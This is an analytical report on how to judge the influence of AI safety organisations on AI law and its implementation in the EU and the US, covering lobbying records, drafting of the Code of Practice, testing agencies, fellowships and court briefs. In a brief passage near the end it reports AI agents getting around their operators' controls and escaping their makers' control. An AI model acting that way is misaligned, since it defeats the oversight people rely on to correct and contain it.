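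Lobbying records fill only part of the gap. Most organisations that want to lobby the Parliament have to join the EU's Transparency Register, but Suresh and colleagues point out that much of the disclosure is voluntary and that it is hard to find out which laws a lobby targeted. Since 2019, members in certain key positions have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, which shows who had access but not what anyone said.

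Journalists have found more specific evidence. Tallberg and colleagues cite a *Time* report of June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to water down the Act. The company had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, one of its models, was not a high-risk system in itself, and the final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, however, so OpenAI can't take sole credit. President Emmanuel Macron of France lobbied openly for exemptions that would help Mistral, a French AI company. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had called since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. The final Act does cover them, though it places lighter duties on the companies than some members of the Parliament had wanted.

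Even a single number in the final Act is hard to score. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to Chun and colleagues, this figure was reportedly a compromise between the Parliament, which wanted 10^24, and the Commission, which wanted 10^26. The lower threshold is stricter because it covers more models.

On a scale that counts powers of ten, 10^25 is exactly halfway, so each side's preference attainment is 0.5. On an ordinary scale, 10^25 is far closer to 10^24:

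1 − (10^25 − 10^24) / (10^26 − 10^24) ≈ 0.91

The side that wanted the strict threshold now scores 0.91 and the other side 0.09. The first scale makes more sense because developers tend to increase computing power by multiples. But a researcher who wanted to show that one side had won could choose the second. Neither result shows which organisations persuaded the Parliament or the Commission to take their positions. Much also depended on the code of practice that officials and outside experts wrote later.

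### Blocking a federal override

Companies that disliked state AI laws could try to have Congress override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many such laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

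The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats and the bill needed only a simple majority. If every Democrat opposed the ban, a coalition needed to persuade only four Republicans to defeat it, and persuading more would not have changed the result.

Blackburn's withdrawal ended the compromise. She said the ban could let technology companies exploit children, creative workers and conservatives. Those reasons are much closer to the campaigns by child-safety groups and the music industry, which is important in Tennessee, than to warnings about catastrophe. AI safety organisations may still have helped to organise the opposition or persuaded other senators. To claim credit for Blackburn's vote, they would need evidence that they had reached her directly or had worked through the groups she listened to.

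A funder who credits the coalition as a whole can still ask what each member contributed that the others could not. One group may have known a particular senator, for example, and another may have noticed early on that a bill of several hundred pages contained the clause.

A coalition can't block a proposal permanently, because its supporters can try again. Later in 2025 they tried to put an override into the annual defence bill and failed. Suppose each attempt had a 0.5 chance of passing without the coalition and a 0.2 chance with it, and that the attempts were independent. The chance that state laws survived both would be:

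without the coalition: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

with the coalition: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The coalition would have raised the chance of survival by 39 percentage points. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a researcher should assess the campaign over the whole period and not just the vote in July.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An order can't repeal a state law, so the coalition's win still had value, but it hadn't ended the dispute. The July vote also made other successes possible, such as SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later. The ban would probably have prevented California from enforcing it.

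### When both sides support the law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report serious incidents and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the text closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

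AI safety organisations had campaigned for the RAISE Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it after the changes. SB 53 likewise had the support of the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic. If a safety organisation and a company both asked for published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and the law contains all three, each scores full marks for preference attainment. They would score the same even if one had written the law and the other had only endorsed it.

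A company may also wait to endorse a law until it looks likely to pass, when the company has little to lose and may earn some goodwill. Anthropic gave a commercial reason as well as a public one for supporting SB 53. It argued that without common rules, competition could push developers to reduce their safety programmes. A law that mostly requires what Anthropic already does would be a small burden on it and would bind its rivals.

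A company's public statements can also differ from its leaders' political spending. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who introduced the act. The president's donations are his own, so they don't prove that OpenAI opposed the law, but a researcher who recorded only the company's statement would miss them.

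The provisions on which the supporters disagreed are more informative. California dropped its audits and New York cut its largest penalties by 90 per cent, which suggests that companies and trade associations had more influence over how much the laws would cost them. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline when it could have adopted California's easier 15 days. If a safety organisation had fought for the 72 hours while companies asked Hochul for 15 days, the deadline would be better evidence of its influence than the rest of the law.

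## Putting rules into practice

Before New York can enforce its 72-hour deadline, officials will have to decide how much a company must know before the 72 hours begin, how much detail a first report needs and whether to fine a company that files late. Most laws leave choices like these to the agencies that carry them out, which define terms, set technical standards, hire staff, divide up budgets and decide which violations to pursue first.

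Such choices can matter more than the wording that lobbyists fought over. The US government's centre for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If Congress required thorough tests of every major model but left the budget unchanged, the centre would probably complete few of them.

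### Indicators after adoption

Researchers can look for influence at this stage in working groups, contracts, official guidance and secondments (temporary loans of staff to government), and in whether a practice survives an election.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Seat in a working group | The organisation could comment while officials could still change the text | Whether anyone acted on the comments |
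| Government contract | An agency was willing to pay for the organisation's expertise | Whether the agency had already chosen its policy |
| Recommendation that appears in guidance | Preference attainment on a specific point | Whether officials had planned it anyway or heard it from others |
| Secondment | Someone from the organisation worked inside government at the time of a decision | Whether that person affected the decision |
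| Survival after a change of government | The practice probably has support beyond the officials who began it | Who created that support |

Seats, contracts and secondments are forms of access that vary enormously in value. Before the 2023 summit, CLTR's head of AI policy spent a day a week in a British department, which offered far more chances to influence officials than a place in a meeting of several hundred people.

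Survival is a harder test to pass, because a new government often has political reasons to drop its predecessor's programmes. But some programmes survive only because nobody bothered to abolish them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most policies on the 98 issues they studied stayed the same for years.

### Who took part in the EU Code of Practice

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are "relatively underspecified" because legislators added them late. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

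The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code (Euronews, 2025), including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Commission's AI Office had selected them for their expertise and independence. Their appointment shows that the office respected people close to AI safety organisations, but it does not show that those organisations had lobbied successfully.

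Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model developers also had a separate workshop on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops, which implies that just over 30 developers were invited.

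Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Google was right by headcount, since developers were fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations, but developers had much more time with the drafters. In the larger meetings, other participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute themselves, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible.

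Legislators had already made this inequality likely. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the AI Act gives model developers a leading role in drafting the Code and others a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and published its findings during the drafting, so it had a reason to stress the companies' advantages. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports more mixed views from civil-society groups. Some alleged that American companies had privileged access, while others praised the openness of the process but struggled with its speed and technical difficulty. Many groups had only one or two people to follow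 the whole process, so they may have been unable to use the access they had.

Contractors may also have affected what the drafters read. The Commission hired two consultancies and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the process. Insiders told the investigators that the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments. The first draft alone drew 354 survey responses, so whoever summarised them could make an argument more or less prominent. CEPS's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the consultancies had business ties to model developers. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. This doesn't prove that anyone slanted a summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators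 that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

### External testing, from first draft to final text

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code, so researchers can follow a single requirement through the process. One of the most disputed requirements was for outsiders to test a model before its release. The AI Act's preamble leaves this open, since it mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* is the source for the first draft's clause, and an encyclopaedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the source for the final one.

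| Text | Outside testing before release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and third parties | None in the clause |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for risks where the company can't show that its model adds nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to judge | The company searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor |
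| Final Code, July 2025 | Independent external evaluators test the model | The model is "similarly safe" to one that complies with the Code, or the company can't appoint a qualified evaluator |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains the changes to its clause on outside testing. Some participants had wanted stricter requirements than the first draft's, and others had wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Companies warned that there were still few qualified testers and that the clause could turn into a system of official approval before release. In response, the drafters limited the requirement to specific cases. They also made clear that companies could reject the testers' recommendations and need not submit the results before release.

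This is good evidence that companies influenced the exceptions, because the people who changed the text gave the reason, as legislative staff did for California's SB 53. But companies that wanted voluntary testing lost the main argument. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies were still calling the external assessments "burdensome" after the third draft appeared in March 2025. The drafters kept them. The final text looks stricter than the second draft in one respect, since a company must compare its model with one that complies with the Code rather than with any model on the market.

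It is harder to say who deserves credit for keeping the requirement. The drafters mention "other stakeholders" who wanted mandatory testing, but don't name them. An organisation that claims to have originated the idea must at least have proposed it before the first draft came out on 14 November 2024. It could have done so in the earlier public consultation, which received 427 submissions. Even then, Bengio and his colleagues may have favoured outside testing before they read any submissions. A record of someone persuading the drafters to resist the companies' objections would be much stronger evidence.

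Civil-society groups did worse on discrimination. In lobbying papers submitted to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The drafters made that change in the third draft. The identical wording suggests the two companies coordinated, but it doesn't show that their papers caused the change. Loss of human control, a central concern of AI safety organisations, stayed on the compulsory list.

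The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), made available by the 5Rights Foundation, protests against the draft and points out that the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI treats biased outputs as a well-established harm. Bengio had chaired both that report and the working group on technical safeguards, so the critics were citing one of the drafters against the draft. Scoring civil society as one bloc would average a success on testing with a defeat on discrimination, although different organisations cared most about each issue.

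Companies also had influence that no other participant had, because they could refuse to sign. One civil-society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to win them over. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 developers that later signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

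Outside pressure may have affected the timetable too. The Code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Uuk isn't neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted the rules, but he followed the negotiations closely.

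### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal demands for information to companies. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August.

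One set of demands for information covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. Another, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific, but an accurate count of safety investigations would require checking which companies received which questions. A company can receive a demand for information without having been found to break the law.

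About 21 months passed between the first draft's clause on outside testing and the first formal questions about whether companies were doing it. An organisation that campaigned for the clause could have reported a success to its funders in July 2025, but nobody could have known then whether the clause would change what companies did.

Interpretation of the Code also continues. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on one commitment in the Code, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries to produce a detailed checklist. If companies follow the checklist, the report will have influenced how they work without changing the Code's text, so a comparison of drafts would not detect that influence.

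### The American institute under three names

Biden's 2023 executive order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI models. The department then set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do much of this work. The order had not created the institute, so the institute remained when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The compulsory reports on large training runs depended more on the order and lost their main basis when it was revoked.

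The institute relied on voluntary cooperation. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and set up a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a reference page with machine-written summaries, reports that the consortium had more than 280 members. In a group that large, membership alone is weak evidence that an organisation had officials' attention.

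In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the department said the center would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

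These names can mislead anyone who searches documents. A search for "AI Safety Institute" would make it look as if the office closed in 2025, and a search for "artificial intelligence" may now miss much of what its successor writes. Tracking what the office does is safer than relying on names.

| Practice | Under Biden | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large training runs | Required by the executive order | Order revoked |
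| Voluntary tests before release | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements renegotiated, and new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Consortium of outside bodies | More than 280 members | Continues as the NIST SI Consortium |
| Public reports on models | Published | Stopped |
| Annual budget | About $10 million | $10 million |

OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* dates the new testing agreements to May 2026. The agreements suggest that testing did not continue through inertia alone, since officials had to negotiate them. But ABC News reports that the office's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that his replacement resigned a few months later and that no permanent head had followed. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the office to report to it informally.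 Critics feared political interference with the office's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring more money.

Congress could make the office harder to abolish by establishing it in law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, had called licensing the wrong path, so his support is evidence that government testing appeals to people who reject much of what AI safety organisations want.

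### Who can claim credit for what survived

When CAISI replaced the institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". As an advocacy group, it has an interest in finding continuity, but it attributed that continuity to broad support from both parties, industry groups and the public.

AI safety organisations had argued for government testing since 2023, but it would be hard to show that the office would have closed without them, because several others also wanted it to survive. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. Companies may prefer dealing with one expert office to answering questions from several agencies, and favourable test results could reassure their customers. The administration also had national-security reasons for testing models.

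The organisations may have a better claim to have made testing start sooner. The first agreements date from August 2024. Suppose officials worried about cyberattacks would have begun similar tests in August 2025 anyway. If the organisations caused the earlier start, they can claim only one extra year of testing, even if the programme lasts for another ten. They could claim more only if they also improved the later tests or kept the programme from ending.

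Implementation is harder to study than adoption partly because its effects take time to appear. In February 2025, after Trump revoked the order but before Lutnick renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with Scale AI. The partnership's first benchmark, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes, appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. For those 20 months, a list of partnerships would have included this one but shown nothing about what it produced.

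Many people may also contribute to one document. That same month, NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that one of the consortium's task groups gave feedback. A member of that group could truthfully list the guidance in its annual report. But to show that the member influenced the guidance, a researcher would need the draft the group saw, each member's comments and the changes that followed.

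Reports that summer of AI agents escaping their makers' control are at most a partial explanation for the guidance. They came too late to have started the work, because the White House had recommended work on AI incidents in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. They may still have sped up the work or changed its focus.

Confidentiality is a further obstacle. If government testers find a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it before release, outsiders may never hear of it. Since CAISSI stopped publishing its reports, researchers have had even less evidence. Former staff could fill some gaps, but the former officials in the ABC News story spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

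### Outside audits in 2026

Rules on outside testing depend on who counts as independent and qualified. Under the EU Code, a company can avoid external evaluation if it can't appoint a suitable evaluator. This exception is harder to use when there are more suitable evaluators, so an organisation that trains or accredits them could strengthen the rule without lobbying to change it. The organisation might also gain customers, which would give it a financial interest in the rule.

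The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. The paper argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Paying evaluators through a separate body would give them less reason to please the companies they test.

American rules remain looser. California's legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53, and the federal government has relied on promises. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary pact with Trump in September 2026 that includes a provision for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. An AI policy organisation that had asked for outside audits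 could count the pact as preference attainment, but the audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they may inspect and whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

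## Access to legislatures, executives and courts

The voluntary pact of September 2026 is some evidence of who could reach the president. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta made their commitments at the White House, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Lobbying reports for two AI policy organisations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the American Security Fund, list only the House and the Senate as contacted. Companies may have more access to the executive, and AI policy organisations to Congress, but each branch of government also lets outsiders in differently and keeps different records.

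| Branch | Main ways in | What the public can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Lobbying, staff briefings, fellows | Quarterly lobbying reports, fellows' profiles | Which members and staff, on which dates |
| White House and agencies | Meetings, advisory boards, secondments | Lobbying reports, some meeting logs, documents released on request | Most contact with career officials, and much of the White House's own paperwork |
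| Courts | Lawsuits and friend-of-the-court briefs | Nearly everything the parties file | How judges used what they read |

Access also lasts longer in some parts of government than in others. 80,000 Hours estimates that the White House has about 2,000 staff, roughly a tenth of them political appointees who leave by the end of an administration. Career officials in the agencies stay when the president changes. Congressional staff nearly always choose one party and stay with it, so their usefulness to an organisation depends on how much power that party holds.

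### What lobbying reports disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government above fairly low thresholds to report every quarter what they spent, which issues they raised and which bodies they contacted, but not which officials. The act exempts testimony and public comments, and in the executive branch it covers only contacts with senior and political officials. A think tank analyst who advises a government scientist every week may therefore never appear in the records.

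*Lobbying Report* (2026), a July filing from Anthropic's San Francisco address, is long but does not show which subjects the lobbyists discussed with which government bodies. Under "computer industry" it lists the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury, as well as more than a dozen bills, and subjects such as export controls and military procurement. A reader cannot tell whether the lobbyists talked to Commerce about chips or about jobs. The entries under "science" repeat those under "computer industry", so a researcher who added them up would count the same work twice.

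Counting the bills named in lobbying reports is also unreliable. The lobbying firm Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported on its work from April to June 2026 for the American Security Fund, which advocates AI safety and biosecurity. The report lists the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023 and several other bills that died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The firm had presumably copied them from older reports.

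The amounts of money are more informative, though the periods in this table differ.

| Organisation | Period | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| ARI | July–September 2024 | $230,000 |
| Encode | Filed in July 2025 | $50,000 |
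| American Security Fund | April–June 2026 | $30,000, paid to one firm |

The Meta figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the figures for the other three companies come from Infobae. The rest come from the filings of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), Encode AI (2025) and Allegiance Strategies.

ARI has grown since 2024. According to Legis1, a lobbying tracker, ARI had spent $2.81 million since April 2024 and hired a fourth outside firm in January 2026. Anthropic spent three-quarters of that amount in three months. The AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risks of uncontrolled superintelligence, reported $130,000 across four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Older technology companies still spend far more than most newcomers. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*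 (2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia a combined total of about $7.5 million for the third quarter, but the three amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported, which a company's own total normally includes already. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but these can't change the sum of three reported numbers. They do make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, because tax-law definitions of lobbying can include work on state legislation.

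A similar problem affects the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Legis1 lists two reports for it in the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 spent with the same firm. A researcher would need to check whether one report corrects the other before adding them to get $220,000.

Such errors can't explain the gap in lobbying spending between companies and AI safety organisations. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than sixty times what the American Security Fund paid Allegiance Strategies. But spending measures effort, and a company with good access may need to lobby less. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending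 grew from $210,000 in 2023 to about $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. If the clash contributed to this growth, Anthropic was spending more partly because its access had worsened.

The companies don't all want the same thing either. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and supports export controls, as several AI safety organisations do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The lobbying totals also leave out election money. Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and $20 million of this came from Anthropic. Most AI safety organisations are still heavily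 outspent, but a researcher who looked only at lobbying reports would think their side had almost no money.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Fellows can work inside government offices, where lobbyists have to ask for meetings. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays its fellows to work temporarily in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows in 2022.

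Horizon fellows soon worked for the most influential legislators on AI. In 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who hosted the Insight Forums with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The House science committee and the Senate commerce committee also had fellows. Photographs from that September's forum show at least two Horizon fellows in a room closed to journalists. They attended as senators' staff, so a count of invited participants would miss them.

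A later article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the White House. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also recruited Horizon fellows. This suggests that the programme can reach Republicans as well as Democrats, but the nine-to-six split doesn't show a preference for Republicans. If each of the 15 congressional placements had been equally likely to go to either party, at least nine would have gone to Republicans about 30 per cent of the time.

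Critics see the programme as a way of buying access. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows shouldn't draft legislation on subjects where their backers stand to gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that only seemed independent. Critics point to Moskovitz's financial interest. He invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

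Horizon replies that Congress badly needs the expertise and that nobody tells the fellows what to do. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

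Zwetsloot's answer on screening is incomplete. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A funder that chooses people who already agree with it does not need to instruct them. So Horizon could be telling the truth about instructions, and the critics could still be right that the money affected which views were represented in the offices where fellows worked. Those offices still chose whether to take a fellow and whether to listen to them.

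The office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is the most promising place to look for actual influence. While a Horizon fellow worked there, Banks's staff drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill.

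The fellow was there before the bill, so the claim of influence passes a hoop test, a condition it must meet but that doesn't prove it. Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to write the bill, and many Republicans without a fellow are also hawkish on China. Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already intended to work on chips. Congress left the measure out of the final defence act, so any influence was limited to the proposal.

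This self-selection affects every comparison between offices with and without fellows. Suppose offices with a Horizon fellow introduce an average of 1.5 AI bills per year and all other offices average 0.3, but those among them that asked for a fellow and didn't get one average 1.2. The fellows then account for at most 0.3 of the 1.2-bill difference between offices with and without fellows, and most of the difference exists because offices interested in AI ask for fellows. Horizon presumably knows which offices asked and didn't get a fellow, so it could make this comparison possible by releasing the list.

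### Secondments, logs and advisory boards

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and non-profit groups. The best-documented AI case involves CSET, the Georgetown research institute. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the case using documents released under the Freedom of Information Act.

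The documents show who hired Buchanan, what for and who paid him. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, which weakens the charge that access was purchased. A critic could answer that Open Philanthropy had already funded CSET, the institute that made Buchanan an obvious candidate. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Horizon pays its fellows itself, so the point about taxpayers does not apply to them.

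In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued more broadly that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence the administration "from the inside", and named Moskovitz. Buchanan replied that he had broken no rules and had reported only to the president and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts.

The effect of the secondment is harder to establish. Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, so he probably influenced policy. But to credit CSET with that influence, a researcher would need to show that its research persuaded him, or that the White House would have appointed someone with different views if CSET hadn't lent him. The article also points out that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls, but a letter from 2025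 is poor evidence of what moved officials in 2022. The Washington Examiner itself concedes that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties don't mean the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

Matheny then moved to RAND, and he has said that its analyses informed new export controls and the 2023 executive order. The same small group may therefore have supplied both officials inside the White House and advice from outside it, which makes it nearly impossible to trace a given idea to one organisation.

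Freedom-of-information documents are unusually good evidence because the people who wrote them didn't expect them to be used as evidence. But they come late, and these appeared about four years after Matheny left the White House. They also cover only what somebody asks for, and journalists ask about people they already suspect. A similar request about staff with ties to AI companies might have produced just as many documents. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers, so nobody could use it to get the same records from a Senate office.

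White House visitor logs can help show who has access, but presidents decide whether to publish most of them. The Biden administration did so, and the Trump administration has not. Even published logs are crude evidence, since they record names and times but not what people discussed, and they leave out video calls.

Advisory boards publish their members' names. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, formed in April 2024, had 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Civil-rights leaders, academics and a Brookings researcher also had seats, but no AI safety organisation did. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. AI safety organisations seem to have had better access to the Biden administration through personal contacts than through its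 formal boards.

### Briefs and lawsuits

Courts have the most complete records and give outsiders the least opportunity for private access. A judge isn't supposed to discuss a case with one side alone, so outsiders have to file documents that everyone can read. They usually file a friend-of-the-court brief, in which an organisation that isn't a party to the case offers arguments or information.

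An amicus brief is much weaker evidence of access than an invitation to testify. The Supreme Court no longer requires permission to file one, and lower courts often grant it, so filing shows that the organisation wanted to be heard. It would be far better evidence if the judge adopted an argument that only this brief made, and this would be easy to find because judges usually explain their decisions in writing.

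In December 2024 Encode asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief supported Musk's request to stop the company from converting into a for-profit business during the case, and argued that the conversion would harm the public's interest in safe AI. The judge refused Musk's request in March 2025. Encode therefore had access to the court but no visible influence on that decision.

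Two months later OpenAI announced that its non-profit parent would keep control after all, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Critics of the conversion, including former OpenAI employees, had petitioned both officials. The attorneys general may have influenced the decision more than the court did, but their meetings with the company left far fewer public records than the lawsuit.

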